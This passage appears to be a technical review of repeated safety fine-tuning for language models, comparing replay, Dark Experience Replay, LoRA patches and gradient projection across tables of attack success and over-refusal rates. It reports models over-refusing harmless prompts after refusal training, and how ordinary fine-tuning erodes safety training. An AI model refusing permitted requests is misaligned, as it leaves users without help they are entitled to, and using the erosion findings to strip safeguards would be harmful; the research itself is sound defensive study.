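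Removing the anchor was far worse. After one round, Llama answered 76% of the harmless prompts with the anchor and none without it. With ordinary refusal training on fresh attacks, and replay of ordinary prompts in place of the anchor, Llama answered 40% of the harmless prompts after one round and 3.6% (nine prompts) after three. By then, no attack succeeded on the requests used for training.

This is the most direct evidence that over-refusal can compound when refusal training is repeated, but it comes from one run on one model. It doesn't show that refusal training is worse than self-distillation at the same level of safety, because the two methods had blocked different numbers of attacks after one round.

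Applying different methods in turn can also lower multiple-choice scores. Akhondzadeh and colleagues started with a version of the same Qwen model that other researchers had hardened by training it on a wide variety of harmful prompts. That training had lowered its MMLU score from 78.9 to 77.3, and two rounds of self-distillation lowered it further, to 75.5. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 84% originally to 50% after the other researchers' training and 35% after self-distillation. Over the same stages, the share of harmful requests on which attacks succeeded fell from 100% to 44% and then 1%.

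### How far each update runs

The damage also depends on when a developer stops each update. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed Mistral-7B through one continuous run of 500 training steps. The training combined ordinary dialogues with a pool of 180 attacks, which the program kept improving against the current model, and pushed the model away from harmful answers and towards one fixed refusal. The study shows how much the results can change during training, but it doesn't test separate updates, because it used a single run on a model with no earlier instruction training.

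| Measure (%) | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 100 | 66 | 23 |
| Success rate of a fixed set of attacks | 0 | 3.5 | 25 |
| Success rate of attacks rebuilt for that checkpoint | 0 | 41.5 | 61.3 |
| Everyday prompts with an at least partly helpful answer | 0 | 63 | 87 |

Over-refusal fell as training continued instead of accumulating, but safety fell too. At step 50, the model blocked every attack but also refused every everyday prompt. By step 500, it answered most everyday prompts but gave in to most of the attacks built for that version. The fixed attacks made the later versions look much safer than they were, which is a reason to rebuild attacks after every update.

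Lan and colleagues also switched off the model's refusals at step 50 by removing three directions from its activations. Every answer to the 60 everyday prompts was then empty or nonsensical. The updates therefore seem to have damaged more than the model's willingness to answer, although removing the directions may have caused some of the damage.

Each update starts from the balance between resisting attacks and avoiding over-refusal that the previous update reached. Two developers could train on the same attacks in the same order and get opposite trends if one of them trains a little longer on ordinary dialogues each time. Fixing the number of training steps in advance is therefore risky. It is safer to save several checkpoints during each update, test them all for resistance to attacks and for over-refusal, and keep the best.

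### Diminishing gains in safety

Later rounds also tend to improve safety less. *CHASE* (2026) describes three rounds between an attacker and a defender, and tests the defender on five attacks not used in training. The defender's average score for harmful answers (lower is safer) fell to 0.272 after the first round, 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third. The 43% reduction reported for the first round implies a starting score of about 0.48, so the successive improvements were about 0.21, 0.11 and 0.05.

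If each round of updating does similar damage to general behaviour but adds half as much safety as the round before, later rounds are less worthwhile. The attacks may also get weaker. In the same experiment, the attacker needed more attempts to get past the stronger defenders, and the answers it did get were much less convincing. Training on such weak attacks could reduce the model's ordinary abilities to protect against threats that hardly matter. A developer might do better to skip an update when the newest attacks rarely work or yield little of use.

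The best training recipe may also change between rounds. *ReSI* (2026) therefore chooses the attack sources, training method and data mixture afresh in each round. This makes sense because the best mixture varied so much between models and datasets in the single-update experiments, but it means repeating the resource-intensive search for a good mixture every time.

### Restarting from a fixed checkpoint

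Wang and colleagues' approach can stop changes to the weights from accumulating. The developer keeps the original checkpoint and a growing file of attacks, and for each release trains a new copy of the original on the whole file plus ordinary examples. Even the twelfth release is then only one training run away from the original, and it does not inherit small losses from earlier releases. Keeping all past attacks in the file should also help preserve earlier fixes.

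The drawback is that the training set grows with each update. Suppose the developer in the invented example adds 1,000 attack examples a month and always includes the same 20,000 ordinary dialogues. Attacks then make up about 5% of the training examples in the first month and 37.5% in the twelfth. That shift could raise over-refusal even though every version starts from the same weights.

To hold the share at 5%, the developer would need 240,000 dialogues by the twelfth month. Over the year, they would train on about 1.6 million examples, compared with 252,000 if each update started from the previous version and used only that month's attacks. The training time is still manageable for a small model. Sun and colleagues' refusal training with replay took about four hours on 20,000 examples, so the twelfth update would take roughly two days at the same speed.

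Restarting does not reduce the loss from a single update, which occurs again each time. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the second defender was still about seven points worse at mathematics than RR. A restart also replaces many small updates with one large one, which may do more harm, as it did for Llama under DPO without replay.

Restarting also does not remove the refusal shortcut. If the training file fills with attacks that resemble ordinary technical questions, every restart will teach the model to refuse the ordinary questions too, so the developer would still need to add harmless versions of each new attack.

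Restarting from an old checkpoint would also discard any other improvements made since, such as better handling of spreadsheets, unless the developer trains them in again. It may cause more negative flips between successive versions, because each version comes from a separate training run instead of a small adjustment to the last.

How much restarting helps remains uncertain, because Wang and colleagues did not also train a second defender from the first one. Their results can't be compared directly with those of Akhondzadeh and colleagues either, because the two groups used different methods and tests, and Wang and colleagues had trained on XSTest. A fair comparison would train two copies of one model on the same stream of attacks, restarting one copy each round and continuing to train the other. It would need enough rounds for a slow loss to show, a new kind of attack in each round, and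 a test of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and that neither copy had seen.

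## Can later training undo earlier safety training?

Later training can undo much of it, whether that training is a new safety update or ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data.

### Three safety updates in a row

Arif and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against toxic language, then gender bias, then harmful requests. They did this by adding a prefix, a sequence of 50 learned vectors placed before every prompt. All three stages trained the same prefix, so later stages could overwrite what earlier ones had taught.

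To measure toxicity, they had the model continue 120 sentence openings 25 times each and counted an opening as a failure if any continuation was toxic. To measure bias, they counted sentences with gendered words in the model's answers to 144 prompts. For the last stage, they counted safe answers to 77 harmful requests.

| Prefix | Openings with a toxic continuation (%) | Sentences with gendered words (%) | Harmful requests handled safely (%) |
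|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66 | 10 |
| Trained on toxicity only | 43 | 70 | – |
| One prefix, trained on all three in turn | 85 | 18 | 94 |
| Three stacked prefixes | 93 | 22 | 100 |
| Average of three separate prefixes | 99 | 56 | 8 |

By the end of training, the single prefix handled 94% of harmful requests safely but had lost most of its protection against toxicity. In a two-stage run that stopped after the bias stage, the toxic rate was 58%, so the refusal stage probably eroded that protection more than the bias stage did.

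Stacking, in which the researchers froze each finished prefix and trained a new one alongside it, did no better. The model processes all the prefixes together, so a new one can still change the effect of a frozen one. Averaging the prefixes removed nearly all their benefit.

The test sets are small, so the gap between 85% and 93% is only ten openings, and the gap between 94% and 100% is five requests. The rise from 43% to 85% is too large to be chance, but the 43% starting point is uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere reports rates of 12.5% and 18.3% for this model with toxicity prefixes. If those figures are closer to the truth, the later stages undid even more of the earlier safety training.

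Replay did not protect the toxicity training in the two-stage run. The toxic rate was 58% whether or not half of the second stage's examples came from the first stage. A prefix trained only on bias appeared to eliminate toxicity, but the model's text had become very repetitive, so it had probably stopped writing normal continuations.

These three updates trained different behaviours: milder language, neutral pronouns and refusals. In Mou and colleagues' series of jailbreak updates, the overall attack success rate fell at every step, probably because each update taught the same response to a new disguise. A developer who trains against one jailbreak after another may therefore lose less of the earlier safety training than this experiment suggests. The prefix also holds only about 200,000 numbers, so it may have been too small to store all three behaviours.

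### Repeated training on harmless data

In the *SafeAnchor* experiments, researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on five domains in turn, using 5,000 examples from each. Its safety score, an average of refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell after every round. It started at 91.4 and dropped to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law, 43.6 after code, 32.7 after finance and 24.9 after the fifth domain.

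One remedy estimates which directions in the LoRA weights matter most to safe answers, then removes most of the part of each training step that lies along them. It also tests refusals after each domain and retrains briefly on safety examples if the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%. With this method, the score was still 81.6 after five domains. Most of the protection came from changing the training steps, since the brief retraining ran only three times in 15 rounds. After three domains, the full method scored 85.2, compared with 64.8 for mixing 10% safety data into each domain.

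Bach and colleagues tested which training examples weaken safety most. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, selected by gradient size or at random. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with examples whose gradients were near the median. Many of the examples with large gradients had terse answers, such as a single label, where the model would normally write a paragraph. A mismatch in format can apparently erode safety even when the content is harmless.

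The researchers then trained three models on four tasks in sequence, using only the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients were closest to the median. Compared with standard training, this reduced the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages, from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. Scores on four tests of general ability were mostly within a point or two of those after standard training. The method needs no safety data but requires 51% more computation.

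### Dark Experience Replay

Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores the old model's predictions as well as its examples. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The developer runs the safe model on a few hundred harmful prompts with their refusals and saves its logits. The new training then minimises two things at once:

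total loss = loss on the new data + λ × average squared difference between current and saved logits

λ sets how strongly training keeps the model's logits close to the saved ones. Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, "Sorry" and "Here", and the safe model scores them 4 and 1, which gives "Sorry" a 95% chance. If training on maths moves the scores to 3 and 2, that chance falls to 73%, and the penalty, the sum of the squared differences, is 1 + 1 = 2. Reducing this penalty pulls the scores back towards 4 and 1. Ordinary replay would treat "Sorry" as the only right answer and keep pushing its chance towards 100%.

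Alssum and colleagues compared DER with five other continual-learning methods. They first trained Llama-2-7B for safety on 10,000 examples, half of which were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths problems, film reviews or code. The table gives the attack success rate after each task.

| Method | How it protects safety | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
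|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| DER | Replays examples and matches saved logits | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Refresh Learning | Replays examples, with a small unlearning step first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A-GEM | Corrects steps that would raise the loss on saved examples | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps internal representations of the new data near the old ones | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
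| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both rounds of training | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalises changes to weights important for safety | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

Refresh Learning was slightly safer than DER here, but it scored eight points below standard fine-tuning on film reviews. DER's advantage appeared when 10% of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Its attack success rate stayed between 1.7% and 5.9%, while A-GEM's reached 16.6%. When 30% of the maths data was harmful, DER's rate was 4.8% and that of Learning without Forgetting was 59.9%. DER also needed little storage, as cutting the saved examples from 250 to 50 raised its rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

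Models trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with about 1% after standard fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues do not report the rate before fine-tuning, so DER may have raised over-refusal or preserved what was already there.

### Supplied answers or saved logits

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested these possibilities separately. In each of their three tasks, they mixed 5,000 task examples with 500 replay examples, of which 350 were harmful prompts with refusals and 150 were harmless prompts with helpful answers. One version trained the model on the supplied answers, as ordinary replay does. Another trained it to match the original model's logits, as DER does. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. The table gives averages over three task orders.

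| Model and training | Attack success rate (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) | Harmless OR-Bench hard prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Saved logits | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
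| Supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Saved logits | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Saved logits preserve the original model's behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the hardest harmless look-alikes. Supplied answers made both models safer than they were at the start but greatly increased over-refusal. Combining the two methods led to less over-refusal than supplied answers alone, especially on XSTest.

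The mix of replay examples also mattered. With both signals active, the researchers cut the share of harmful examples among the 500 from 70% to 50% and tested Mistral on two task orders. Refusals of the OR-Bench prompts fell by 11 to 15 points, while the attack success rate rose by one to six points.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked each model's refusal direction, which was a poor guide to safety. In Mistral, saved logits kept this direction almost unchanged (a similarity of 0.98 to the original, where 1 means identical). Supplied answers rotated it considerably (0.72) but led to a far lower attack success rate.

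### Is safety easier to forget than ability?

After the first three domains in the *SafeAnchor* experiments, the unprotected model had lost 48 points of safety but only 1.3 points on MMLU. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this contrast directly in an earlier paper, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They paired three safety tasks with three ability tasks and trained Llama-2-7B on each pair in both orders, with 2,261 examples per task. In all nine pairs, the model lost more accuracy on the safety task when it was trained first than on the ability task when that was trained first. The average losses were 17.9 points for safety and 3.8 for ability.

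Those averages exaggerate the difference, because the ability scores had less room to fall. One ability task uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores about 50%. The model scored 61.1% on it, then 53.7% after training on questions about social bias, losing two thirds of its margin over guessing. When the training order was reversed, its score on the bias questions fell from 98.0% to 84.5%, a larger drop in points that still left most of the skill.

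The safety tasks involved labelling toxic statements, answering questions about social groups, and responding gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark, so they also differed from refusal training. The losses on the first two tasks were uneven across groups. In one pair, accuracy on statements about Muslims fell ten points more than the average.

A model can lose abilities as suddenly as it loses safety. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, standard training on medical questions cut Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 32.5 points. Refusal may still be especially vulnerable to ordinary fine-tuning, because customer data consists almost entirely of answers. Training on it reinforces answering, which conflicts directly with refusing but not with knowledge of history or chemistry.

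The order of tasks matters in some experiments and makes little difference in others. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama without replay, science questions raised its attack success rate from 5.8% to 10.4% if they came first. When they came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. In the *SafeAnchor* experiments, by contrast, the unprotected model's safety score ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders of medicine, law and code. A task that did little harm once may therefore do more after other training.

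Ung and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why some tasks fade faster. Training moves the weights towards a low point in the loss, like the floor of a valley. If the walls are steep, a small later movement raises the old loss sharply. For small movements, the increase is at most roughly:

½ × steepness × (size of the weight change)²

Training on two of the three safety tasks ended in sharper loss minima than training on the ability tasks, and the model forgot those two tasks the most. Developers can control the size of the weight change, and halving it cuts the formula's bound on forgetting to a quarter.

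### How much comes from training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor training settings cause much of the reported loss of safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the number of examples per step and the number of passes through the data. Better settings lowered the attack success rate after training from 15.96% to 4.62%, with similar scores for ordinary conversation. Keeping a running average of the weights during training, which stops the model from moving abruptly away from the original, lowered the rate to about 3%. Neither change used safety data. However, the researchers counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, which is a crude test.

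This criticism probably applies to some of the largest losses above. In the later experiment where the attack success rate reached 66%, Alssum, who also worked on this paper, used a learning rate that Kim and colleagues call high, with only five examples per step. The comparison is loose, because LoRA often works well at higher learning rates than full fine-tuning.

Training settings can't be the whole explanation, though. In that same experiment, training on film reviews raised the rate to only 6.2% under identical settings. Kim and colleagues themselves found a rate of zero after training on 15,000 examples from another instruction dataset, ORCA. When Bach and colleagues capped the size of the gradients, Qwen2.5's average attack success rate fell only from 36.7% to 31.2%. It makes sense to find gentle settings first and then measure what replay or filtering adds.

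### Evidence about general behaviour

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model towards answering, so most of these experiments can't show how quickly over-refusal would build up under safety updates.

In the *SafeAnchor* experiments, three rounds of unprotected LoRA training lowered MMLU scores by 1.3 points for Llama-2 and 1.4 for Mistral. Repeated retraining therefore need not destroy general knowledge, though these rounds taught useful skills rather than refusals. None of the paper's eight main benchmarks measures over-refusal.

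Arif and colleagues trained repeatedly for safety, but they tested MMLU only after a single toxicity prefix. The score hardly changed for Llama-2 (45.7 to 45.1) or Llama-3 (66.0 to 65.9), but it fell from 49.4 to 44.0 for Aya-23, the model whose toxicity fell furthest. They also report that answers to harmful requests became less fluent after the third stage, measured by how well another language model could predict the text. Models fully trained for safety showed a similar change in their separate refusal experiments, so the change may largely reflect the switch from harmful answers to refusals.

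DER could also be used in reverse, by saving the original model's logits on ordinary prompts and training the model to match them while it trains on attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' benign anchor works this way, except that its target changes each round. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the original model as the target throughout. After three tasks, refusal rates on both sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones were within three points of their starting values for Llama and within about five for Mistral.

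That result comes from training on code, summaries and science questions, which do not contradict the saved behaviour. Refusal training, however, contradicts helpful answers to prompts that look like attacks. Contradictory data can make a large difference. With A-GEM, attack success rates stayed below 2% when the customer's data was harmless, but rose to between 6.8% and 16.6% when a tenth of the data taught the opposite of the safety training.

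## Does confining the update to a few directions protect the rest?

Refusal training usually changes every weight in a model, although it is only meant to change how the model answers attacks. LoRA and gradient projection both restrict the changes training can make. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA blocked nearly all jailbreaks against Llama-3.1-8B and lowered its MMLU score by one point. Sun and colleagues found that gradient projection worked best and that LoRA could do more damage than unrestricted training. In their worst case, LoRA cut the same model's instruction-following score from 67.3 to 16.8.

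### LoRA as a safety patch

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input, a list of several thousand numbers, by weight matrices. LoRA changes a weight matrix W as follows:

new weights = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here A and B are the two thin matrices that LoRA trains, r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling factor. With a rank of 8, A has eight rows, so multiplying it by the layer's input gives eight numbers, each measuring how far the input points in one direction. B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. If all eight are zero, the output doesn't change. An ideal safety patch would produce large numbers for attacks and numbers near zero for ordinary requests.

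Mou and colleagues trained rank-8 patches on 4,050 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and no ordinary examples, though the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model worked best with rank 16. The table gives scores before and after refusal training with LoRA, on the same tests they ran when they trained all the weights.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (WildJailbreak) | 40.1 → 7.8 | 18.3 → 0.5 | 56.7 → 7.2 | 29.6 → 6.1 |
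| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 7.65 → 7.64 | 7.43 → 7.31 | 6.55 → 6.20 | 8.17 → 7.97 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 70.4 → 69.5 | 54.5 → 53.5 | 56.8 → 53.4 | 75.5 → 73.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 71.2 → 70.2 | 45.8 → 45.6 | 10.0 → 12.6 | 74.8 → 71.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 80.9 → 81.2 | 68.6 → 68.4 | 40.2 → 40.2 | 81.2 → 80.4 |

Training all the weights on the same data had cut Llama's and Mistral's MMLU scores to below 10. For the smaller Qwen model, LoRA also beat replay on both safety and mathematics. However, LoRA lowered the MMLU scores of Mistral and the larger Qwen model by two to three points, too much to be chance on a test of 14,042 questions. After LoRA, 6–8% of the jailbreaks still worked on three of the four models, whereas training all the weights had stopped almost all of them.

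LoRA did not help DPO in the same way. It preserved general scores, but Llama's attack success rate fell only from 18.3% to 11.2% and Qwen's from 40.1% to 29.4%.

### Does safety have its own directions?

Mou and colleagues explain these results geometrically. The singular value decomposition breaks a layer's weight matrix W into pairs of input and output directions. An input along one direction produces an output along its paired direction, multiplied by a strength called the singular value. The input directions with the largest singular values have the most influence on what the layer does. If a safety update responds only to input directions that W doesn't use, it should not interfere with W.

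To test this, they took the eight strongest input directions of each original matrix and the eight strongest of its update, and computed the similarity between each direction in one set and each in the other (0 means at right angles, 1 means identical). They kept the largest of the 64 values for each matrix and examined the matrices with the highest values. Those values were typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 after training all the weights.

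The measurement is not enough to support the explanation. A matrix with 4,096 input directions normally uses all of them to some degree, so no update can avoid them all, and the test covers only eight. Low similarity would also arise by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016. The largest of 64 such values is about 0.04, and the largest across the couple of hundred matrices in a model would be about 0.06. A random update of rank 8 would therefore pass the test, whether or not it harmed the model.

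Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a similar lack of overlap and linked it to forgetting. They compared the output directions of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. LoRA introduced "intruder dimensions", strong new directions that resembled none of the original ones. Training all the weights almost never did this. When they reduced the strength of the intruder dimensions after training, the model recovered much of its ability to predict ordinary text and lost very little of the new skill. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of their comparisons, but adding directions that are new to the model can evidently still cause forgetting.

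It is also doubtful whether safety has directions of its own. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights, then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new weight change that lay along the safety directions improved maths more than keeping an equally large random part, but it also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

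They then replaced a fifth of the maths data with harmful answers and removed the part of the update that lay along the safety directions. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. This experiment tested how to protect safety from later training, the reverse of the present problem, but it still gives reason to doubt that LoRA succeeds by finding a region of the weights reserved for safety. A small patch could leave ordinary answers unchanged without any such region, as long as ordinary inputs rarely activate the patch.

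The best evidence from Mou and colleagues concerns the possibility that refusing jailbreaks is simply an easy behaviour to add with a small change. They measured how far each kind of training moved the model's internal states on 400 ordinary and jailbreak instructions. LoRA refusal training moved these states less than full refusal training did on ordinary instructions and more on jailbreaks, although it changed the weights by more in most layers. They also trained LoRA patches for finance and for code on 4,000 examples each, and both harmed Llama's general performance more than the safety patch did. Whether LoRA protects a model therefore depends on what the model is being trained to do.

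Training can also enforce the separation. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that restricts each safety update Δ to a layer's weights W so that Δ × K = 0, where K holds the inputs the layer receives when the original model processes general reasoning data. Then (W + Δ) × K = W × K, so the layer's output on those inputs stays the same however large the update is. However, a large and varied sample of data would fill nearly all the available directions and leave almost no room for the update, so in practice such a method has to protect only the most important directions.

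### Gradient projection

Sun and colleagues protect the model's loss on general examples rather than its internal states. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), works in four steps:

1. Choose a small reference set for each ability to protect. They used 200 examples of helpful answers from UltraFeedback and 200 of truthful answers from HaluEval, a dataset about false statements by language models.
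2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set.
3. Before each safety step, subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions, then update the weights with what remains.
4. Recompute the reference gradients regularly, because they change as the weights move. The main experiments did this every 30 steps for refusal training and every five for DPO.

In the earlier two-weight example, the reference gradient was (1, 0), the safety gradient was (−0.6, 0.8), and the ordinary step raised the maths loss by 0.06. Projection sets the first entry of the safety gradient to zero, so the step becomes (0, −0.08). This step leaves the maths loss unchanged and keeps 64% of the safety progress. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected gradient reduces the safety loss fastest.

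Two reference gradients may overlap, and subtracting both in full would remove the shared part twice. The method therefore first makes them perpendicular, using a standard procedure called Gram–Schmidt. Suppose a model has three weights, and the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) for maths and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for facts. The procedure subtracts from the second gradient the part it shares with the first, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and scales the result to length one, giving (0, 1, 0). If the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48), protecting maths alone keeps 64% of the safety progress. Protecting both keeps only the last entry, which leaves 23% (0.48²). Protecting more abilities can slow the safety training further.

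### What projection preserved

The table shows the hardest test, in which Sun and colleagues applied refusal training and then DPO. Higher is better for every score. The WildChat score is the share of toxic messages from real conversations that the model refused.

| Model and test | Original | Plain training | With projection | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
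| Qwen: WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen: instruction following (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen: factual recall (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen: MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen: graduate science (GPQA) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 99.9 |
| Llama: WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama: instruction following (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 16.8 |
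| Llama: factual recall (SimpleQA) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama: MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama: graduate science (GPQA) | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 | 10.3 |

For Qwen, projection prevented almost all of the loss in instruction following caused by plain training, with little change in safety. The model passed 67 fewer of IFEval's 541 prompts after plain training, but only two fewer after projected training. For Llama, projection prevented about 60% of the loss, but the model refused fewer toxic messages than after plain training. Replay preserved slightly more of Llama's instruction following than projection did (59.2), but with a StrongReject score of only 75.7.

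Sun and colleagues also summarise each method as an "average gain", the mean percentage change from the original model over ten safety and general tests. For Qwen, this is 34.0% with plain two-stage training and 42.7% with projection. Of that 8.8-point difference, 7.5 points come from SimpleQA, where the share of correct answers rose from 0.53% to 3.03%, or from about 23 to 131 of its 4,326 questions. The gain in instruction following, which would matter more to most users, adds only about two points, and small losses elsewhere offset part of it. The average also depends heavily on starting values. For plain training, refusing four times as many toxic messages counts as a 311% gain, which accounts for 31 of the 34 points.

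In refusal training on Qwen, the choice of reference examples for the projection had a large effect. Plain training left SimpleQA at 0.8 and IFEval at 57.3. Projection with only the UltraFeedback examples barely raised these scores (to 1.2 and 58.0), while the HaluEval examples alone produced nearly all of the improvement (3.7 and 62.9). Adding the UltraFeedback direction made no clear difference.

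More surprisingly, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K also restored factual recall, to 3.4, and raised instruction following to 60.6. Maths problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA asks for, so projection was probably not protecting individual facts. It may have preserved something more general, such as the tendency to answer a question directly instead of declining. Counting refusals on SimpleQA would test this explanation. If it holds, much of the reported recovery would reflect fewer refusals rather than restored ability.

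As few as 50 examples per ability gave most of the benefit. During DPO, Qwen's IFEval score was 61.2 with 50 examples, 64.3 with 100, 61.9 with 150 and 63.4 with 200. These scores follow no trend, so differences of two or three points between settings are probably noise.

How often training recomputes the directions matters more. After DPO, the SimpleQA score was 3.4 when training recomputed them every five steps, 2.9 with every ten, and 1.5 with no recomputing, which was no better than plain DPO. Recomputing every two steps gave the highest StrongReject score, 80.6, but lowered IFEval to 59.9. Sun and colleagues compared these settings on some of the same benchmarks they used to report the method's success, so the reported results may be slightly too favourable.

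Refusal training took about 235 steps, so refreshing the directions every 30 steps means eight refreshes and 16 extra gradient calculations on small batches. That should lengthen training by a few per cent, whereas replay more than doubled the time. DPO took about 78 steps with 16 refreshes, so refreshing lengthens it by a larger proportion. The method also has to store two directions, each with as many numbers as the model has weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, that takes about 32 gigabytes.

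### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is exact only for an infinitely small step. Suppose that the maths loss in the two-weight example has a curvature of 10 along the second weight. The projected step of −0.08 then raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.08² = 0.032, about half of the damage that projection was meant to avoid. The step also changes the reference gradient from (1, 0) to (1, −0.8). If training keeps using the old direction, the next identical step raises the loss by another 0.096. The protection therefore soon fails if training never refreshes the basis.

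The derivation also assumes that each step is a simple multiple of the projected gradient. Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. If the reference gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected safety gradient is (0.8, −0.6), the two are perpendicular. Adam's first step would move both weights by the same amount, along (−1, 1), which is not perpendicular to the reference gradient. The rescaling might also explain why Qwen's StrongReject score after DPO was 72.6 with projection and 63.6 without it, even though projection should only slow safety training. An optimiser that keeps step sizes roughly constant would enlarge whatever gradient remains after projection.

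Projection removes helpful overlap as well as harmful overlap. If the first entry of the safety gradient had been 0.6 instead of −0.6, the ordinary step would have improved both maths and safety. OGPSA would still remove that entry, giving up the improvement in maths and 36% of the safety progress. A developer could instead use A-GEM's rule, which corrects a step only when that step would raise the reference loss.

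The protection also covers only what the reference sets represent, and neither set contains harmless requests that resemble attacks. These experiments did not measure over-refusal, so whether projection reduces it is unknown from them. In the proofreading example, the developer could add harmless half-finished guides as a third reference set. But Lu and colleagues found that harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes have very similar gradients, so protecting the look-alikes could remove most of the safety training. If the two gradients had a similarity of −0.9 (negative because one set teaches refusing and the other teaches helping), the projected step would keep only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the progress. Projection works best when the abilities to protect have little to do with the behaviour that the update changes, but answering harmless look-alikes is closely related to refusing harmful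 requests.

Sun and colleagues tested projection over two stages of training on the same 10,000 harmful prompts, not over a series of updates against new attacks. In a long series, each update could still cause a small loss. Replay can repair such losses, but projection is designed only to prevent new ones. The reference gradients also come from the current version of the model, so they don't pull it back towards the original. The nearest test of a longer series is in *SafeAnchor*, where projection, with occasional safety retraining, kept most of a model's safety through five rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. Whether projection would preserve ordinary abilities through five rounds of safety updates is an open question.

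### Why LoRA succeeded in one paper and failed in the other

The two groups' results conflict less on the tests that both ran. After one round of LoRA refusal training, the MMLU scores of both Llama and Qwen fell by about one point in Mou and colleagues' experiments and by two points in Sun and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues found the large losses on IFEval, where Llama fell by 16 points and Qwen by 13, compared with 10 and 7 when training changed all the weights. Mou and colleagues' patches might have caused similar losses that went undetected, since none of their tests measures whether a reply follows precise instructions. However, scores held up on their mathematics test, which requires long written replies.

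The training also differed:

| | Mou and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 4,050 jailbreak prompts | 10,000 harmful questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Rank | 8 | Not reported |
| Stages | Refusal training or DPO | Refusal training, DPO, or one after the other |
| Instruction-following test | None | IFEval |

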